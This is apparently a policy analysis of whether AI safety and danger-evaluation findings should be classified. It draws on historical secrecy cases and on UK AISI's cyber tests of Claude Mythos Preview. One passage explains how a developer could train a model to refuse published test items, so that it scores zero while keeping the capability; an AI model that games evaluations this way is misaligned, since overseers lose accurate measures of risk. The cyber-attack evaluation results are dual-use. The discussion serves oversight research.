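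An additional assessor would take time, but the Federation considers the delay manageable. The centres are also less independent of the government than of the companies, because they work under contract to the Defense Department. They could catch a technical error in a secret test but might be less eager to complain that the government was hiding too much.

The other repair is to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, would publish them after consulting the NSA and CISA. This could help small defenders a good deal. For example, if the criteria included maintaining software that many hospitals rely on, a three-person project might qualify where a large retailer would not. Published criteria would at least let a rejected applicant argue that it met them.

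De Mooy's proposals concern what happens during and after a review:

- If the time limit expires, the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.
- Every review ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes, with written reasons and a way to appeal.
- The government publishes yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.
- If a review leads to a restriction, the public hears promptly and learns the basis for it.

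Officials could do nearly all of this without revealing any test problems. The automatic release is the riskiest part. A complicated model might need more than 30 days of testing, and officials might restrict it hastily to meet the deadline.

An older memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes equipping the civilian testers to do classified work themselves. It would expand CAISI, raising its annual budget from the current $10 million to $67–155 million, with a further $155–275 million for setup. The centre would run sensitive tests on a small computing cluster, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, secure enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the models. The same people could then see the secret results and write the public version.

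But money wouldn't guarantee a public version. CAISI already knew how to write reports for outsiders when the White House told it to stop. De Mooy would therefore require the reviewers to notify Congress or an inspector general if they failed to report. After repeated failures, their authority would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

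## Whether secrecy keeps knowledge from rival states

Classifying a discovery only makes sense if it keeps rivals from the knowledge for a useful time. In the best-documented cases, that time ranged from almost nothing to about sixteen years. A secret can end in several ways:

- Theft: a rival's spies copy it, or someone who knows it gives it away.
- Independent discovery: the rival's own scientists work it out.
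- Inference: the rival sees that something works, or that people are behaving as if it does, and so knows what to look for.

Classification works mainly against theft. It can slow a rival state's independent discovery by withholding papers that would have helped, but it can't prevent that discovery. It keeps a rival from inferring a finding only if nobody uses or mentions the finding where the rival can see.

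### The atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was still a teenager, separately told Soviet intelligence how the plutonium bomb worked before the Manhattan Project had tested one. Both men had clearance and needed the information for their jobs. The Soviets could check one account against the other. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki, on 29 August 1949.

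Historians disagree about how much time spies saved the Soviet bomb project. In 1951, a congressional committee estimated 18 months or more. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which implies a saving of two or three years. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, is more sceptical, because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project, distrusted the stolen material and made his scientists check it, and because the project's main bottleneck was uranium. Perfect American security might therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb by very little or by as much as about three years.

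Secrecy itself also gave the Soviets a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that well-known American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. The same silence helped to mislead the Germans about graphite. The bombing of Hiroshima later showed every government that a bomb was possible, and within a week the United States published an official account of the project that let readers rule out many dead ends.

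Secrecy worked better against countries without good spies. American scientists worked out the design of the modern hydrogen bomb in 1951. The Soviets tested their own version in 1955, apparently after finding the main idea themselves, but France didn't test one until 1968. Money and politics caused some of France's delay, so secrecy doesn't account for all of it.

An ally that obeys the rules and doesn't spy may lose more from secrecy than a rival does. British scientists helped build the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with Britain, which didn't test its own bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. In June 2026, the US export-control directive against Anthropic similarly cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

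In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tested how well secrecy still kept others from designing a nuclear bomb. It asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public sources, and in under three years they produced a design that experts thought would work. They still couldn't have built it without plutonium. Plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make and hard to hide, and that difficulty has probably kept more countries from building a bomb than secrecy about its design has. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent for AI, but a rival that already has a large computing cluster can often try out a new method within weeks of learning it.

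### How British intelligence invented public-key cryptography

Cryptography is a closer comparison, because a cryptographic method consists almost entirely of knowledge and mostly protects people. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, so armed forces had to distribute and guard huge quantities of keys. Ellis describes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* how he found a way around this problem at GCHQ, Britain's electronic-intelligence agency.

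James Ellis had come across a wartime telephone report that proposed having the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, which they could do because they knew what they had added. An eavesdropper would hear only noise. Ellis realised that two people could communicate securely without sharing a key in advance if the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle, but he didn't know how to do it in practice.

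Clifford Cocks found a way in November 1973:

1. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them and sends the product, N, to the sender. An eavesdropper may see it.
2. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder.
3. The recipient uses the two primes to recover the message. Anyone else would first have to work out which primes make up N, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large numbers.

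A few months later Malcolm Williamson devised a related scheme, and then a simpler one that lets two people create a shared key over an open line.

GCHQ kept all of this secret, but researchers outside government soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the general idea in 1976, a little over six years after Ellis. Later that year they published the method for creating a shared key, three months after Williamson had finally written up his version for colleagues. In April 1977, less than three and a half years after Cocks devised his method, three researchers at MIT described RSA, which is nearly the same.

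GCHQ kept its own role secret for much longer. It disclosed the work only in 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reported at the time that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. The agency didn't publish facsimiles of Ellis's two original papers until 2016. For most of that time, anyone could use the mathematics, and the secrecy mainly kept historians from knowing who had thought of it first.

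Ellis makes a reasonable case for the secrecy. He writes that most scientists gain by publishing, but that cryptography has its "fullest value" when potential adversaries know as little as possible. His argument fits code-breaking and military codes better than it fits a method for protecting everyone's messages. In late 1977, GCHQ was still only considering uses for the method, which the public already had. Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, told an audience at MIT that the agency had not been "instinctively keen" to share with outside academics. In *Front doors and strong locks* (2016), he explained that the method became transformative when academic work met the companies building the internet, and that almost everything people do online now depends on it.

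The delay may not have harmed civilians much. Hannigan also noted that the computing was expensive in the early years, and in 1973 there was no online banking to protect. But GCHQ couldn't have known how long the method would stay secret or how valuable it would become. An official deciding today whether to classify a new way of detecting deception in a model faces the same uncertainty.

### The NSA tries to review academic papers

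While GCHQ kept its own work secret, the NSA worried about research by outsiders. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published much of the new research. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking laws on arms trafficking and classified information. Hellman and his colleagues were due to present work at an IEEE conference that autumn.

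The conference went ahead. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982) reports that faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that month, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. A classified Senate Intelligence Committee study had examined allegations that the NSA was harassing scientists.

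Other attempts were clearly official. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, had applied to patent. It lifted the order within about two months. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that the NSA wanted to fund part of his research instead. He refused, partly because he feared the agency could classify the results, and the foundation eventually paid for the work.

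The NSA then settled for the voluntary reviews that Corson described, and rarely asked for changes. None of this kept public-key cryptography from a foreign government, since the main papers were already in print. It mainly affected American researchers, who lost months at most.

Strong public encryption could make foreign messages harder for the agency to read. A 1981 study for the Commerce Department, published by NTIA, argued that focusing on this risk took too narrow a view of national security. It said that the growing vulnerability of civilian communications could itself threaten the country, and that companies and universities were making progress in cryptography despite the restrictions.

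### Differential cryptanalysis

A method for breaking codes is a much better example for supporters of secrecy. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's work led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the full encryption procedure but not the reasons for its design.

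Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally gave the reasons. Don Coppersmith had helped to design DES, and by 1974 his team knew of a powerful attack that nobody had published, now called differential cryptanalysis. It works roughly like this:

1. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages, with the same chosen difference between the two messages in each pair.
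2. DES mixes the secret key into both messages in the same way, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them.
3. DES then looks up small pieces of each message in fixed tables. With a badly designed table, a given difference going in often produces the same difference coming out.
4. The attacker follows the most likely differences through all the rounds of encryption, and uses the pairs that match the prediction to work out parts of the key.

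IBM chose the tables to make this very hard. Even the best attack known in the early 1990s required getting the target machine to encrypt more than 100 trillion chosen messages. But anyone who read the design rules for the tables could have worked out the attack they guarded against. After talking to the NSA, the team kept the rules secret because publishing them would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

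Parts of differential cryptanalysis appeared in public in 1988, and the full method followed in 1990, about sixteen years after IBM knew of it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who developed it most fully, learned only later that IBM had found it first. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, they put the secrecy at 18 years, counting up to when Coppersmith told them. But nobody outside the Soviet services could tell whether Soviet cryptanalysts had also found it.

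The secrecy harmed other people. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, and researchers broke two versions of it using this method or an early form of it. IBM had known for well over a decade how to guard against such an attack. DES users had that protection without knowing why, but designers of other ciphers didn't have it. The secrecy also made people suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES, when the designers had in fact secretly strengthened it.

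Publishing DES probably helped to end the secret. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* says that DES did more than anything else to "galvanize the field of cryptanalysis", because it gave researchers a serious algorithm to study. Researchers worked out several of the hidden design rules from the tables alone. Once Biham and Shamir had the attack, they could see that DES resisted it far better than chance would explain. A company that releases a model with an unusually good safeguard gives outsiders the same kind of clue.

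Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret longer than public-key methods because few people outside government were looking for it, and the small group who knew about it had already built protection against it into the product. AI is a far larger, well-funded field in which many groups work on the same problems at once.

### How far behind rivals are in AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Anthropic's June forecast of six to twelve months is similar, but it was only a guess and covered all competitors, not just Chinese ones.

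Secrecy explains only part of the lag, because Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips. The estimate covers general ability, so a rival could be further behind at hacking, or nearly level.

The lag between American and Chinese models gives a rough idea of how long findings about dangerous capabilities would stay secret. If the NSA secretly learns that an American model can break into a certain kind of power-station controller, Chinese testers could learn much the same from their own model once it is equally good at hacking. With a lag of about seven months, a ten-year classification would outlast the secret by more than nine years.

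Methods can spread even faster. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning and most of the training method, but announced that reinforcement learning had produced the improvement and that longer thinking gave better answers. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and a paper explaining how to train it. OpenAI's research chief acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas, although OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. All three routes may have been at work in this case.

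The public record of spying at AI companies is thin compared with Gladstone's claim that every leading American lab is "almost certainly" compromised. It includes these cases:

- Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026.
- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The company believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government, according to The New York Times, and did not tell the FBI.
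- Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models.

According to public reports, none of these people were after safety research. Classifying it would not have stopped any of them, although the tighter security that comes with classified work might have caught Ding. The companies behind the fraudulent accounts needed no stolen documents, because they learned from a product anyone could buy. But the public cases are only those somebody detected, and a competent intelligence service tries to avoid detection. Gladstone could be right, but its anonymous interviews can't settle the question.

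### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

If AI models can break into classified networks, classifying a finding protects it much less. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA.

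The remark was second-hand, and nobody from the NSA was there to confirm it. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the official hearing notice, lists an open session with four witnesses, all from a trade association or research institutes. The remark may still be true, but Warner was arguing for mandatory tests of new models and an alarming example helped his case, which is a reason to look for better evidence.

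Later accounts were milder. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that an unnamed official confirmed a joint exercise with US intelligence agencies. But the official said only that the model had identified certain flaws within hours, and that this didn't mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

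Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later said it would be a mistake to read the claim literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out the caveats. Straight Arrow reported that the NSA had used the model to probe its own networks. People testing their own networks may start with access that a foreign spy would have to gain first.

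Even if Mythos did no more than find real flaws in secure systems within hours, a rival with a similar model might find some of them too, and the secrets on those networks would become easier to steal. The NSA can fix the flaws it found, so the danger depends on whether it does so before a rival finds them. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in June that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They wanted the export-control directive lifted, so they had a reason to play down the model's abilities.

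### How long a secret might last

To see how theft and independent discovery combine, suppose that a rival's scientists would rediscover a finding once a year on average, and that its spies would steal it once every two years on average. Suppose also that the two are independent and that their rates stay constant. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI safety research. Researchers have tried to measure rediscovery for only a few kinds of secret, including software flaws.

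The rates add up to 1.5 a year, so the secret lasts 1/1.5 of a year on average, or 8 months. The chance that it survives for t years is exp(−1.5t), which is about 22% for one year and about one in three million for ten years, the default length of classification.

| Invented case | Rediscovery per year | Theft per year | Average life of the secret | Chance of surviving a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
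| Starting case | 1.0 | 0.5 | 8 months | 22% |
| Nobody can steal it | 1.0 | 0 | 12 months | 37% |
| Poor security | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4 months | 5% |
| Rivals know that it works | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.4 months | 3% |
| Few people are looking | 0.06 | 0.5 | 21 months | 57% |
| Few are looking, and security is good | 0.06 | 0.05 | 9 years | 90% |

Better security does little to prolong a secret when rediscovery is common. In the starting case, even perfect protection against spies adds only four months to the secret's average life. But if rediscovery is rare, cutting theft to a tenth extends that average from less than two years to nine. The rare case uses a rate of 0.06 a year, or roughly one rediscovery in sixteen years. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about that long, though a single case can't establish a rate.

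The case for classification is strongest for an unexpected discovery that few people are pursuing and that can be used without being revealed. Most test results about a model's dangers don't qualify because they are too easy to reproduce. An unusual alignment method might qualify, but such methods are also what advocates of publication most want rivals to have.

The benefit is also smaller than the table suggests if the finding would have stayed private anyway. A company with poor security might keep its method exclusive for four months, and classification with better security might extend that to eight, so the government would gain only four months.

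The model measures only the time until the first rival learns the secret, although the hydrogen bomb shows that others can remain ignorant for years afterwards. It also assumes constant rates, but rediscovery probably becomes more likely over time as computing gets cheaper and more researchers enter the field, so old secrets are less safe than the model suggests.

A government may also not know when a rival has learned its secret. In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, and the Soviets tested one about two months later. The Americans found out within weeks because their aircraft picked up radioactive debris. If a Chinese laboratory rediscovered a classified alignment method, it would leave no such physical trace, and American officials might go on withholding the method from their own researchers for years.

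## What a published danger finding tells attackers and defenders

Supporters of the middle position would publish a test's result but keep the test itself secret. How well that works depends on what each part of a danger finding reveals.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates a test's results from the data it uses, the techniques that draw the capability out of a model, and any dangerous model trained during testing. The table below leaves out such models because they are more tools than findings. It also splits the results into whether a capability exists and how strong it is, because these two kinds of information have different uses.

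| Layer | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | A reason to try it, or to fund a weapons programme | A reason to prepare, e.g. by spending more on fast patching |
| How strong it is | A guide to which model to use and which targets are too hard | A sense of how urgent the problem is and which defences still work |
| How testers drew it out | A method that may work on similar models | For researchers, a way to repeat the test and see whether the score is too low |
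| The test items | Material for training a model to do the same | For researchers, a way to find mistakes in the test |

Further down the table, attackers generally gain more and fewer defenders benefit.

### UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave the results of independent tests. The main test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take humans 20 hours.

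Mythos Preview finished the first simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a separate set of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It did not finish a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office-computer part of that network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial machinery.

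In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Because UK AISI published the number of attempts, outsiders can check how strong the evidence of improvement is. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as 3 versus 6 out of 10 would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The change from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence alone, but the newer version is probably better because it also finished Cooling Tower.

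UK AISI disclosed some of its method too. It allowed up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and found that performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker could conclude that spending more on computing is worthwhile, although anyone who used such a model for long would probably learn this anyway. The two posts contain no prompts, transcripts or task content, and refer readers to a separate paper for a fuller description of the simulated networks. So in these posts UK AISI published the first two layers in detail, a little of the third and almost none of the fourth.

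The caveats may have been as useful to defenders as the scores. The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model started with network access and was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but that its performance against well-defended ones was still unknown. AISI told organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. A small hospital could follow that advice without knowing anything else about the test.

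Other researchers soon added the missing defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded in 41–100% of cases on undefended simulated networks, but in only 0–55% when AI defenders were present. Models that an organisation can run on its own machines could also defend competently, which matters to a hospital that can't send patient data elsewhere. Attackers can read this too and may learn to avoid well-monitored networks, but they presumably preferred poorly monitored ones already.

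A published score can still mislead. According to Epoch AI, many of the early tests comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were so easy for both models that they hid a large difference in the ability to develop working attacks. Newer, harder tests showed the gap. A bank that had read only the early scores might have thought the two models were equally dangerous.

The May post also shows how a short delay can hurt defenders. In February, UK AISI estimated internally that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. If a utility plans to replace its software over two years, models would be able to complete tasks about 34 times as long by the end at the February rate, compared with eight times as long at the November rate. UK AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, but the difference could still change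 the utility's plans. By the time AISI published the February estimate in May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already substantially exceeded it.

### Why test items deserve more secrecy than scores

Once a test is public, developers can train their models on it, and the test stops measuring risk. Suppose a model can complete 20 of 50 published hacking tasks. A developer that wants a low score could train the model to refuse those 50. The model would then score zero but might still complete about 40% of new tasks of the same kind. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars passed emissions tests that did not reflect how they ran on the road.

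Developers can also train a model on a test by accident, because the huge amounts of internet text they use may include the test and its answers. The model's score then measures its memory more than its skill. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that developers and auditors keep some tests private and make sure these don't overlap much with the training data. They also point out that another developer could use a set of dangerous tasks to train a model to be better at them.

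These are good reasons for the US government to keep the items in its classified cyber tests secret, but they don't apply to the scores, because nobody can train a model on the fact that it completed 6 of 10 attempts.

Outsiders can't find mistakes in secret tasks. UK AISI's estimates for long hacking tasks depend on only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. If one were much easier than it looked, the estimates could shift noticeably, and readers who can't see the tasks have to trust UK AISI to catch this.

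An exam board deals with a similar problem by locking up its papers until the exam and releasing them afterwards. AI testers could do the same with old tasks. Mythos Preview now completes all six of UK AISI's longest tasks every time, so they can no longer separate the best models from each other. They may still be useful for measuring weaker models, including open-weight ones that are catching up, so it isn't obvious when to release them. Until then, a second group of testers could check the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and neither this nor the delayed release requires classification.

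### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, US officials tried to get two biology papers published without the details of their methods. The papers were about H5N1 bird flu, which does not pass easily between people but is often fatal. By February 2013, the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Two teams funded by the US government, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, investigated whether the virus could become contagious among mammals. Each team made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

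In October, eight members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, received the papers by courier. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* says they had instructions to destroy the contents after review. The whole board then debated for more than five weeks. In December it unanimously advised the journals to publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It wanted everyone to hear the warning, but only researchers with a need to know to receive the omitted details.

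The board could not compel anyone, but the journals and both teams agreed. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* agreed on the condition that the government provide a written plan for giving the missing details to all responsible scientists who asked for them as part of their work. In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days. They extended the pause, which lasted about a year.

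The government never set up a working system for sharing the details. Officials said in December that they would try, but by late March they were telling the board it wasn't possible. In WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), board member Michael Imperiale attributed this to "various legal and security impediments."

Export control was one of these impediments. When the two teams agreed to restrict their papers, they lost the exemption for open research and could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues abroad. Under the same rules, the board's international experts could read the revised papers when it met again only after the American and Dutch governments issued special licences, and they had to hand back their copies. Another board member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that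 "no agency was willing to take it on".

This left the board to choose between full publication and none. On 29 and 30 March 2012 it reconsidered the two papers, which their authors had revised, and voted separately on each:

- For Kawaoka's paper, it unanimously recommended publication in full.
- For Fouchier's paper, it voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

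NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term. They expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would help an attacker immediately, and that existing surveillance was too weak for health officials to make much use of it soon. Both groups saw a critical need for a way to share sensitive results with selected people.

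The lack of a sharing system was one reason for the reversal. Another was new information suggesting that the viruses were less dangerous than the board had first thought. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reported that Bruce Alberts, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, said Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. The majority still wanted to withhold any further information that would let someone make a virus both airborne and highly lethal.

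The US government accepted the board's advice on 20 April, and *Nature* published a revised version of Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier's revised paper came out later because the Dutch government kept its own export restrictions in place.

A plan to classify AI test methods and share them with selected researchers could run into similar problems. Many of those researchers work abroad, export rules treat restricted research differently from open research, and an agency would have to vet applicants and answer their requests. The H5N1 board waited about three months for such a system, which never came. Three months is a large part of the time a secret about an AI capability is likely to last, so officials would need the system running before the finding arrives.

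### A reassuring result from a laboratory

Secrecy can also hide reassuring findings. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the common fear that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The study gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus that isn't known to cause disease. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the other half could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

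The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so those filters don't explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial doesn't show that AI was useless. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks and usually got further through the steps of each. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the main measure. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn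 against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

If a government had classified this trial, outsiders would have had only the forecasts and the models' high scores on written biology tests. They might well have concluded that AI had already made a novice more than twice as likely to succeed. Developers might have blocked harmless questions from biology students for little benefit. Researchers would not have learned that the written tests could overstate how much practical help a model gives, or that novices struggled to get correct answers from it.

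The trial also had a security review that didn't involve classification. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing and then authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board, and one of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that might welcome reassuring results. Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance, which made it harder to pick a more convenient one afterwards.

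A government can't easily solve this problem by publishing only the reassuring results. If it usually announced that a new model had passed, attackers would infer from its silence about the next one that something was wrong. It would have to publish both kinds of result or neither, at least for tests that outsiders know about.

Publishing both kinds of finding also helps defenders decide where to spend their money. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reached a much more worrying conclusion about hacking. Someone who read their report alongside the laboratory trial would probably worry more about a small water company's network than about amateur virologists, at least until somebody repeats the trial with newer models.

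### Announcements that give attackers ideas

Even a result published without its methods can point attackers to something they had overlooked. Shevlane and colleagues warn that published test results could encourage governments to invest in new weapons or in tools for digital oppression. They cite the remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. They argue by analogy, though, and give no case in which an AI test result had this effect.

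Some evidence from terrorism suggests that public warnings can attract the wrong people. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning how easy they were to make. But al-Qaeda is believed to have tried and failed to get a biological weapon in the early 2000s, so the idea alone was not enough.

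Published research has also led to weapons that its author never intended. In 1943 Arthur Galston, a botany student, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Holtcamp notes that reviewers would probably not have flagged the thesis as dangerous, since it contained nothing about military uses. A rule for classifying danger findings would not have covered it, even though its publication led to harm.

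A scientific journal made the opposite decision in 2005, when it published an analysis of how terrorists could poison the American milk supply. The analysis was intended to show how to protect the supply, but the government asked the journal not to print it. The editors argued that the public should know about the danger. It is hard to say who was right, because a dairy that improves its security after reading such a paper may prevent an attack without anyone knowing.

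Attackers learn less than they once did from a report that says only that AI models can hack, because so many people already know this. A ranking is more useful to them. UK AISI's charts compare models by name, and a criminal could use them to choose the best one on sale. But the criminal could also try several models for very little money, and a foreign intelligence service can run its own tests. Unskilled attackers probably gain the most from a ranking, though they may struggle to get the best out of the model they choose.

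Hiding even the existence of a capability makes more sense when the capability is unexpected, few people could discover it and nobody can yet defend against it. For example, a model might find a new way around the checks that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. Officials could tell the suppliers first, and the public once the suppliers had fixed the checks. Shevlane and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for reports between developers, in which a company says only that its model has crossed a danger threshold and waits until release to share more. They mainly want to avoid pushing competitors into a race, but a short notice like this would also warn defenders while revealing little to attackers.

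Such a delay would have gained very little in the case of Mythos Preview's hacking skills, because GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated network attack weeks later. UK AISI thinks these skills increasingly appear as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, a rival developer could end up with the capability without reading about it.

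## Whether alignment and interpretability methods are dual-use enough to hide

The H5N1 board first wanted journals to print the results and leave out the methods. That rule would work badly for alignment and interpretability research, because so much of it consists of methods. Supporters of secrecy often call these methods dual-use, meaning that people can use them for both protection and harm. The term covers at least four claims, and each would be a reason for the government to hide a paper from different people.

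| Claim about the method | Who gains from reading it | Could it justify secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| It makes models more capable | Rival developers and the states behind them | Yes, as much as any other secret about building better models |
| It makes models more useful to whoever controls them | Anyone with bad aims who can train a model, such as a dictatorship | Perhaps, if they couldn't manage without it |
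| It reveals how to remove a safeguard | Criminals and other small groups | For a while, if somebody can fix the safeguard in the meantime |
| It speeds up research in general | Everyone, including safety researchers | Rarely, since most of computer science does the same |

One method can fit several rows, so someone can easily prove a mild claim, such as the one in the last row, and then argue as if they had proved the one in the first.

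### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known alignment method that turned out to be worth a lot of money. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that it began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful. Researchers first used it on simple simulated robots and Atari games.

Its commercial value became much clearer in 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and their rankings guided the rest of its training. The imitation stage used about 13,000 requests, the ranking stage about 33,000 and the final training stage about 31,000.

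The contractors preferred the new model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. The smaller model costs much less to run for a company that pays for computing by the hour.

The first claim in the table, that the method made GPT-3 more capable, is less clear. The trained model did worse than before on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they removed most of it by mixing some of the original training material back in. On tasks such as summarising a document, the trained model made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% before. So the training probably didn't teach the model many new skills, but it made the model much better at using the ones it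 had to do what people asked. That fits the second claim better than the first, although the difference might not matter to a customer.

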